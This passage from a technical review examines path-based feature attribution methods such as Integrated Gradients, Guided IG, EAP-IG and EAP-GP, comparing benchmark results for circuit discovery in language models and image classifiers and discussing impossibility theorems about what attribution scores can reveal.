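The path may contribute little to EAP-IG's performance. Hanna and colleagues also averaged only two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, without any blends of the two prompts. EAP-IG outperformed this method only on subject–verb agreement. This may partly be because the two-gradient average equals the average along the whole line if the gradient changes at a constant rate. EAP-IG also didn't estimate patching effects much more accurately than EAP, and across all edges its ranking was further than EAP's from the activation patching ranking. It did better than EAP on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a circuit.

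### EAP-GP follows an adaptive path

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight line still wastes steps on saturated stretches. For one edge in the IOI task, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. Their method starts at the clean end. Each step has length 1 and follows the negative gradient of the squared distance between the current and corrupted outputs, to reduce that distance. The method then averages the loss gradients at these points and multiplies the average by the full difference z_u − z′_u. The path resembles the one in IG², which brings internal representations closer together instead of outputs.

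The path in this construction can't leave a completely flat region, because the gradient it follows is zero there. It also may not end at the corrupted activation, and five steps of length 1 can't reach an activation more than 5 away. The attribution formula ignores how far each coordinate moves at each step. For example, for the function x₁x₂ on the curve (t, t²) from t = 0 to t = 1, a path integral gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying average gradients by total changes gives 1/3 and 1/2, which don't add up to the function's total change of 1.

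Zhang and colleagues found that taking more than five steps could make the circuits worse. Their formula divides by the gradient's norm, so every step has the same length, and extra steps lengthen the path or make it move back and forth around its target. This contradicts their suggestion that the steps grow as the gradient shrinks.

The table shows the percentage of performance that circuits kept after the removal of about 97.5% of the edges.

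| Task | GPT-2 small: EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP | GPT-2 XL: EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 57 | 62 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 83 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 76 | 85 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Gender stereotypes | 90 | 91 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capital to country | 61 | 92 | 94 | 81 | 89 | 92 |
| Word category | 46 | 56 | 67 | 87 | 89 | 94 |
| Later year | 96 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |

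The paper's headline improvement of 17.7 points comes from IOI on GPT-2 small. It is partly due to a dip in EAP-IG's score, which fell from 66 to 62 as the circuit grew from 2.2% to 2.5% of the edges. With 1.9% of the edges, EAP-GP and EAP-IG both scored 65. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, EAP-GP's lead on IOI is under two points, and only the word-category task shows a gap of about five. EAP-GP took 233 seconds on IOI, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

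The success of Hanna and colleagues' shortcut also seems inconsistent with the explanation. The shortcut averages the gradients at the two ends of the line, which should work badly if those gradients are usually near zero.

### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on a common set of four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of its measures is the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. The best score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

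Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG first on average, but its lead over EAP is narrow. On the gap measure, EAP-IG wins four of the eleven comparisons, loses three and ties four. EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP 0.075, and a single result, IOI on Qwen-2.5 (0.02 against 0.15), accounts for all of the difference. On a small model with a circuit the researchers had built in, EAP identified the right edges slightly better. The comparison did not include EAP-GP.

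Later entries to the benchmark made progress mostly without new integration paths. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective strategies combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), found that some EAP-IG scores changed sign between subsets of the training data.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods in *CircuitKIT*. The second column below shows faithfulness on IOI when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. The last column shows how much accuracy Llama-3.2-3B kept on yes/no questions after the researchers used each method's scores to prune 30% of the model.

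| Method | Faithfulness, GPT-2 small | Share of known IOI heads found | Accuracy kept after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.88 | 60% | 87% |
| EAP-IG | 0.70 | 60% | 57% |
| EAP-GP | 0.22 | 67% | 93% |

EAP-GP comes last in one column and first in the other two. Pruning by EAP-IG preserves little more accuracy than random pruning, at 52%. When the outside components took corrupted values instead of zeros, all three methods scored a perfect 1.00. These are single runs, and Seth and colleagues warn against inferring a universal ranking from them. They still recommend EAP-IG as the default. When they scored individual neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG was more faithful than EAP (0.24 against −0.35).

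Search methods can find much smaller circuits. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy on the four larger models tested, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. But when Seth and colleagues compared the methods with a fixed number of components, ACDC did far worse than EAP-IG and took 38 times as long.

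*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all three gradient methods also depend on a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. This prompt is a baseline, and it determines what the circuit explains. In IOI, if the corrupted prompt swaps in a random name, the circuit explains how the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how it chooses between the two names in the sentence.

### Is the straight line special between layers?

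Researchers at Apollo Research adopted IG to measure how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next. Removing features pair by pair takes about d² runs for layers with d features, while IG takes about d times the number of integration steps. They justify the straight path with the axiom about rotated coordinates mentioned earlier, under which an axis that points from the baseline to the activation should receive the entire attribution.

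As stated, the axiom rules out fewer methods than the post claims. If we recompute Shapley–Shubik in the rotated axes, only one coordinate differs between the baseline and the activation, so that coordinate receives the whole attribution. Every other monotone path method satisfies the axiom for the same reason. The axiom singles out the straight line only if we also require the path to consist of the same points whichever axes we use.

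With that condition, the argument works. Let y₁ be the coordinate along the line and y₂ one at right angles to it, both zero at the baseline, and take f = y₁y₂². Since y₂ is zero at both ends, integration by parts gives it a score of

∫ 2y₁y₂ dy₂ = −∫ y₂² dy₁.

Along any path that is monotone in the original axes, y₁ keeps rising, so this score is negative unless y₂ stays at zero. Averaging several paths can't cancel it. For f = y₁y₂, the scores from the two orders in Shapley–Shubik do cancel, so cancellation depends on the function. Only a straight path gives zero for every function and every direction at right angles to it.

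It is less clear that the axiom is desirable. IG gives a zero score to any feature at its baseline value, and the axiom extends this weakness to every direction. Its premise that the axes are arbitrary is also doubtful for the neurons of an MLP, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. And a path that depends on the model can be independent of the axes without being straight. For example, gradient descent under Euclidean distance visits the same points however we rotate the coordinates.

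A straight line in one layer is usually curved in the next, so the scores can depend on which layer's line we use. Suppose a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = x₂², and the output is u₁u₂. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a straight line in u gives u₁ and u₂ scores of 1/2 each. A straight line in x becomes the curve (t, t²) in u and gives them scores of 1/3 and 2/3. Rotating the axes doesn't determine which layer's line to use.

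The benchmark includes two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends the prompts' embeddings and one that blends the activations layer by layer. On the easier science questions with Llama-3.1, blending embeddings left a gap of 0.11, compared with 0.30 for blending activations. On the small model with a known circuit, blending activations identified edges better, scoring 0.81 against 0.71 for blending embeddings, where 1 is perfect.

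Apollo Research acknowledges that the choice of baseline is also an open question. Each layer's average activation seems a natural choice, but a layer's average input doesn't generally produce its average output. For example, if a ReLU receives −1 and 1 equally often, its average input is 0 and its average output is 0.5, but it maps 0 to 0. Attributions measured from one layer's average therefore don't add up to the next layer's activations measured from their own average. One commenter on the post questioned why the derivative at a baseline should matter.

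## Whether the tests show that one path is better

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large network, so researchers can't measure each path's error directly. Instead, they measure something related, such as how the output changes when they remove pixels, or whether the high scores fall on the object. Each of these measures favours certain attributions, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the path.

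### Removing and restoring pixels

The deletion test assumes that painting over a pixel removes its information. But the chosen colour may itself carry information. Consider two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the model

f(x₁, x₂) = 2(1 − x₁) + x₂.

For the input (0, 1), the output is 3. IG gives (0, 1) from a black baseline and (2, 0) from a white one. If the test removes pixels by painting them black, removing x₂ lowers the output to 2 and removing x₁ leaves it unchanged, so the black-baseline scores do better. If the test paints them white, removing x₁ lowers the output to 1 and removing x₂ leaves it unchanged, so the white-baseline scores do better.

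The deletion test that Walker and colleagues used ends in a black image. IG, Left IG and Walker and colleagues' own method all start from a black baseline, while Adversarial Gradient Integration starts from an altered copy of the photograph. Adversarial Gradient Integration came second on all nine insertion, SIC and AIC tests, ahead of Left IG and Guided IG, but fell behind both on deletion for all three networks. The match between a black baseline and the test's black final image may explain part of that reversal, but nobody has repeated the test with another colour to check.

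Insertion and deletion also use images in which each pixel is either present or absent, whereas every pixel is partly present along the straight line. This difference can change which attribution scores better, as the earlier function H = min(1, 4x₁) + 12x₁(1 − x₁)(x₂ − x₃) shows. IG gives (1, 2, −2), although x₂ and x₃ have no effect unless x₁ is partly present. Deleting in IG's order starts with x₂ and leaves the output at 1, but deleting x₁ first brings it to 0. The attribution (1, 0, 0) therefore scores better on the deletion test. That ranking is reasonable for someone who wants to know what happens when pixels go missing, but it doesn't mean that IG's integral is wrong.

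### Retraining the model

A half-deleted photograph looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may fall because of the strange patches rather than the missing information. Researchers use remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to try to avoid this problem. They remove the top-ranked features from the data, train a new model on the altered data and measure how well it performs.

Retraining a model after removing features measures how useful those features are to the new model, which may differ from how the original model used them. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the original model uses only x₁. The correct score for x₂ is zero. But once x₁ is removed, the new model can use x₂ instead without losing accuracy, so x₁ appears unimportant in the test. Removing features can also add information. If the missing pixels form the outline of a bird, the new model can learn to recognise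 birds from that outline.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result with the proof checker Lean. When features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on different ones. No ranking of the features can then be true to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair. Averaging over many models makes the ranking more stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

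### Comparing the scores with marked objects

Localisation scores are valid only if the model relies on the object rather than its surroundings. *Guided Integrated Gradients* reports localisation scores of 0.755 to 0.776 on ImageNet for Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. On Open Images, Grad-CAM scored 0.474, slightly worse than random attributions would. But on the SIC test, which doesn't use the marked regions, it scored 0.662 on Open Images, compared with 0.595 for the plain gradient. The low localisation score could mean that the network uses the background or that Grad-CAM works badly on that network, and the score alone can't show which.

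Even the same marked regions can produce opposite rankings. Zhuo and Ge tested attributions on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with traits such as black hair. They used two localisation measures:

- The probability that a random pixel inside the region outranks a random pixel outside it was 0.705 for IG and 0.653 for Guided IG.
- A measure based on the total attribution inside the region was 0.175 for IG and 0.225 for Guided IG, the best of all seven methods.

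An image of 100 pixels, 10 of them in the marked region, shows how this can happen. If one pixel in the region scores 1 and every other pixel scores 0, all the attribution lies inside the region, but the probability is only 0.55 because most pixels tie. If every pixel inside scores 2 and every pixel outside scores 1, the probability is 1, but only 18% of the attribution lies inside. The probability depends on how all the pixels rank, while the share inside the region can be high when a few pixels hold most of the attribution, as they tend to with Guided IG.

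Another neural network produced the regions for CelebA, so its errors could also affect the scores. The plain gradient scored 0.748 on the first measure, higher than both path methods.

### Problems with a known answer

Artificial data offer more control. XAI-Bench, a set of tests that use such data, draws features from a known distribution and computes labels from them with a known function. Zhuo and Ge trained a small network on these data and compared several methods. Higher scores are better in every column.

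| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Remove and retrain | Match with true Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.033 | 0.458 | 0.332 | −0.060 |
| IG | 0.349 | 0.440 | 0.356 | 0.714 |
| Guided IG | 0.342 | 0.463 | 0.359 | 0.681 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.596 | 0.470 | 0.365 | 0.814 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.370 | 0.435 | 0.340 | 0.901 |
| IG² | 0.610 | 0.486 | 0.377 | 0.833 |

Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's score and an estimate of what the feature adds to the output. Monotonicity is the share of cases in which a feature adds more than the next one in the ranking. Random scores beat both IG and KernelSHAP on monotonicity, so Guided IG's lead of 0.023 over IG on that measure is weak evidence that its path is better. Guided IG's path lowers IG's faithfulness by 0.007, while replacing the zero baseline with training data raises it by 0.247.

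The last column uses Shapley values as the ground truth, which favors KernelSHAP because it estimates them. For min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 3), IG's scores of (1, 0) would count as wrong because the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Knowing the function exactly doesn't settle which attribution is better. The forecasting test by Higgs and colleagues had the same limitation because its reference scores depended on the choice of attribution formula.

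Researchers can also plant a rule in an image classifier. In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) trained networks to respond to small patches called triggers. One network gave the attacker's chosen label to 98% of images with the real trigger, but to only 0.02% of images with a decoy patch. They report that IG, Left IG, Guided IG and Adversarial Gradient Integration all highlighted the decoy too strongly, and that only their own method, Xplain, did not.

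They judged this mostly by looking at the maps. The percentages also describe the predicted label, while the attributions explain a numerical output. A decoy could change that output without changing the label, and it would then deserve some attribution.

Another of their networks needed two patches together. It produced the attacker's label 99% of the time with both patches, but only 2% or 3% of the time with either one alone. This is close to the product x₁x₂, for which monotone paths can give any split from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The planted rule shows that both patches matter, but not how much of the score each should get. Since the path affects this division, tests with planted triggers can't decide between two paths that find both patches, though they can expose a method that misses a patch or credits an irrelevant one.

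### One comparison, several answers

If one path were clearly better, different teams' tests should agree on which one. The table compares IG with Guided IG. Where a paper reported whether Guided IG used anchors, the table gives the results without them. The first column names the method each team was introducing.

| Method being introduced | Test | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Localisation, ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 |
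| Integrated Decision Gradients | SIC, ResNet-101 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | SIC, ResNet-152 | 0.508 | 0.582 |
| Xplain | SIC, ResNet-101 | 0.685 | 0.537 |
| Xplain | SIC, ResNet-152 | 0.702 | 0.472 |
| IG² | Localisation, ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.536 | 0.599 |
| IG² | Localisation, CelebA | 0.705 | 0.653 |
| IG² | Faithfulness, XAI-Bench | 0.349 | 0.342 |

Zhuo and Ge's results could mean that Guided IG suits ImageNet better than faces or artificial data. The disagreement over SIC is harder to explain. Guided IG beat IG on all twelve tests by Walker's team but on only four of the twelve by Kumari's team, even though both teams used ImageNet, the same two architectures, Captum's version of IG and the published code for Guided IG.

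The scores for IG alone differ as much. Its insertion score on ResNet-101 was 0.498 in Walker's experiments and 0.161 in Kumari's, a gap larger than most of the differences between methods within either set of results. Singhi and Kumari's reproduction of IDGI found a similar gap for IG on ResNet-50. Different images, network weights or test settings could cause such gaps, so comparing a new method's score with a number copied from an earlier paper is unsafe.

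Both teams ranked their own method first on all twelve tests. Xplain's success is especially hard to interpret because, with a black baseline, its printed formula follows the path

α² × (2x + noise × x).

This path ends at a noisy image about twice as bright as the input, so the scores don't account for the model's output for the input itself. The tests can't detect this, because they check only whether the ranking finds influential pixels.

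### Why opposite rules can all win

Guided IG first changes the features with the smallest gradients, while SAMP starts with the most influential ones. IG² follows a steep gradient away from the input, and Integrated Decision Gradients stays on the straight line but gives weight only to the stretch where the output changes. All four beat IG on insertion or localisation tests in the papers that introduced them. They can't all have found the one correct path, but they could all improve on IG in different ways.

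The most favourable explanation is that the straight line often passes through blends like those in H, where unimportant features briefly affect the output. In that case, moving x₁ first or last gives the same improvement. For G = min(1, 4x₁) + 3x₁(x₂ − x₃), however, the two orders give very different scores. Gains on photographs don't show which kind of function is more common in real networks.

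The test images may also favour paths that finish some pixels before others. Guided IG and SAMP both create images in which some pixels have their final values and others still have their baseline values. The insertion and deletion tests create similar images, though often with a blurred background. Both methods may therefore capture how the model behaves on the kind of image the tests use, even though they change the pixels in opposite orders. This explanation wouldn't account for the gains from weighting the straight line, and nobody has tested it directly.

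Another reason is that the tests reward connected regions. An object in a photograph covers neighbouring pixels, and a classifier will usually recognise a sharp patch more easily than the same number of scattered dots. XRAI, a method that divides an image into segments and ranks whole segments by their pixel attributions, takes advantage of this. On ImageNet it did far better with ordinary IG than Guided IG did without segments:

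| ImageNet SIC score | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 |

Changing the path raises the SIC score by about 0.05, and grouping the pixels raises it by more than 0.2. Once XRAI has grouped the pixels, the new path adds only about 0.02. A method could therefore score higher on SIC just because its attributions are less scattered, regardless of which features it moves first.

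With a black baseline, Guided IG still localises better than IG after XRAI groups the pixels into regions. On Inception, XRAI scored 0.829 with Guided IG and 0.765 with IG. But when each method averaged over two random baselines, they tied at 0.843. As in several earlier comparisons, a better baseline gave IG most of the improvement that the new path seemed to offer. Grouping doesn't always help localisation. On retinal images, where the signs of disease can be tiny, XRAI lowered IG's score from 0.833 to 0.793.

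The results also depend on the comparison method and the settings. Most of these papers compare a new method with IG from a black baseline, which is easy to beat, and the inventors know best how to set up their own method. Comparisons by people who weren't proposing a path of their own have been less favourable. Kavak and Wachinger found that straight lines from ordinary noise usually matched or beat paths from generative models. In the circuit benchmark for language models, EAP-IG did only slightly better on average than a method without a path.

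Insertion, SIC and AIC are also variations on one test, so winning all three is weaker evidence than winning three unrelated tests. Even when methods score similarly, they may give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

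### A limit on what scores can reveal

Better tests would help to compare paths, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even perfectly computed scores can fail to show how the output would respond to a small change in a feature from its current value. Users often want to know this. For example, a bank customer might ask whether a higher income would improve the chance of a loan.

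A one-feature example shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and let

U(x) = −x/9 for x below 0.9, and x − 1 from 0.9 upwards.

The output of U falls from 0 to −0.1 and then rises back to 0 at the input. Let D(x) = −U(x), so its output rises to 0.1 and then falls back to 0. Both functions output 0 at the baseline and at the input, so by completeness x scores 0 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases U and decreases D. Someone who sees only the score must give the same answer for both models when asked whether raising x increases the output, so they will be wrong about one.

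The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user has a rule for choosing between two possible behaviours near the input on the basis of the scores. Specificity is the rule's worst success rate among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst success rate among models with the second. For any complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

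The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. If the method averages over several baselines, at least some of them must lie outside it. The theorem further assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any chosen behaviour near the input with simple straight pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks can. If the model is known to be linear, the theorem doesn't apply, because the scores then reveal the slopes.

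Bilodeau and colleagues contrast IG with the plain gradient, which is 1 for U and −1 for D at the input, so it correctly describes the effect of small enough changes. The gradient doesn't account for the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which IG correctly reports as zero. The theorem shows that IG's scores measure something different from what many users want to know, not that the scores are wrong.

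### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, and training might rarely produce functions like U and D. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

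IG did poorly on the first question partly because a high score was treated as a sign that raising the feature would increase the output. But an IG score is an average slope multiplied by the input minus the baseline, and that difference can be negative. For f(x) = x with baseline 0 and input −1, the score is −1, although raising x increases the output. Dividing the score by the difference would give the correct slope of 1.

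One of their two baselines was the average of the data, so many features lay below it and had this problem. The other, the minimum value of each feature, avoids negative distances and generally worked better. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every possible rule for using the scores.

Another result about average performance needs a correction. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x at the input 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time. But their proof leaves out the average of x itself, which is valid only if that average is zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 0.2 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and about 0.556, which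 happens about 2% of the time.

### Whether adaptive paths escape the theorem

The theorem applies to Guided IG and other adaptive paths, even though they aren't linear in the usual sense, because Bilodeau and colleagues use a weaker definition of linearity. It only requires that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends on its own function alone. All path methods with a fixed baseline meet this requirement as long as the integral is well defined, because the path doesn't affect the scores of such a model.

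The proof also needs only models of this kind. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that completeness and the dummy axiom determine every score when a function depends on one feature. Adapting the path can't separate U from D, because only one feature affects the output and its score is fixed.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover methods that break completeness, but such methods can still be uninformative. For example, Integrated Decision Gradients gives a function and its negative the same score, so U and D both score about 0.11.

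As stated, the theorem also doesn't cover IG² or Adversarial Gradient Integration, because their baselines depend on the model. A baseline near the input can help with questions about small changes. From a baseline of 0.95, U scores 0.05 and D scores −0.05, so the sign shows whether the output rises or falls. But attributions from a baseline that close don't explain how the output differs from the output for a black image or another distant reference.

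Researchers interpret the theorem differently. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a linear summary can't capture a highly non-linear model. It offers an impossibility result for much simpler functions and proposes scoring groups of features. This somewhat understates the theorem, since U needs only one bend. IG satisfies the theorem's requirements, and the difficulty lies in what users can infer from its scores, so Sarpong and Commey are mistaken in describing the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive. They keep only linearity and build attributions from simple yes/no functions.

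These results don't rank the paths, because every path gives U and D the same scores. For questions about changes near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in ten pixels can alter the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The estimate assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion, such as whether the model relies on a watermark in one corner, than for searching a whole photograph.
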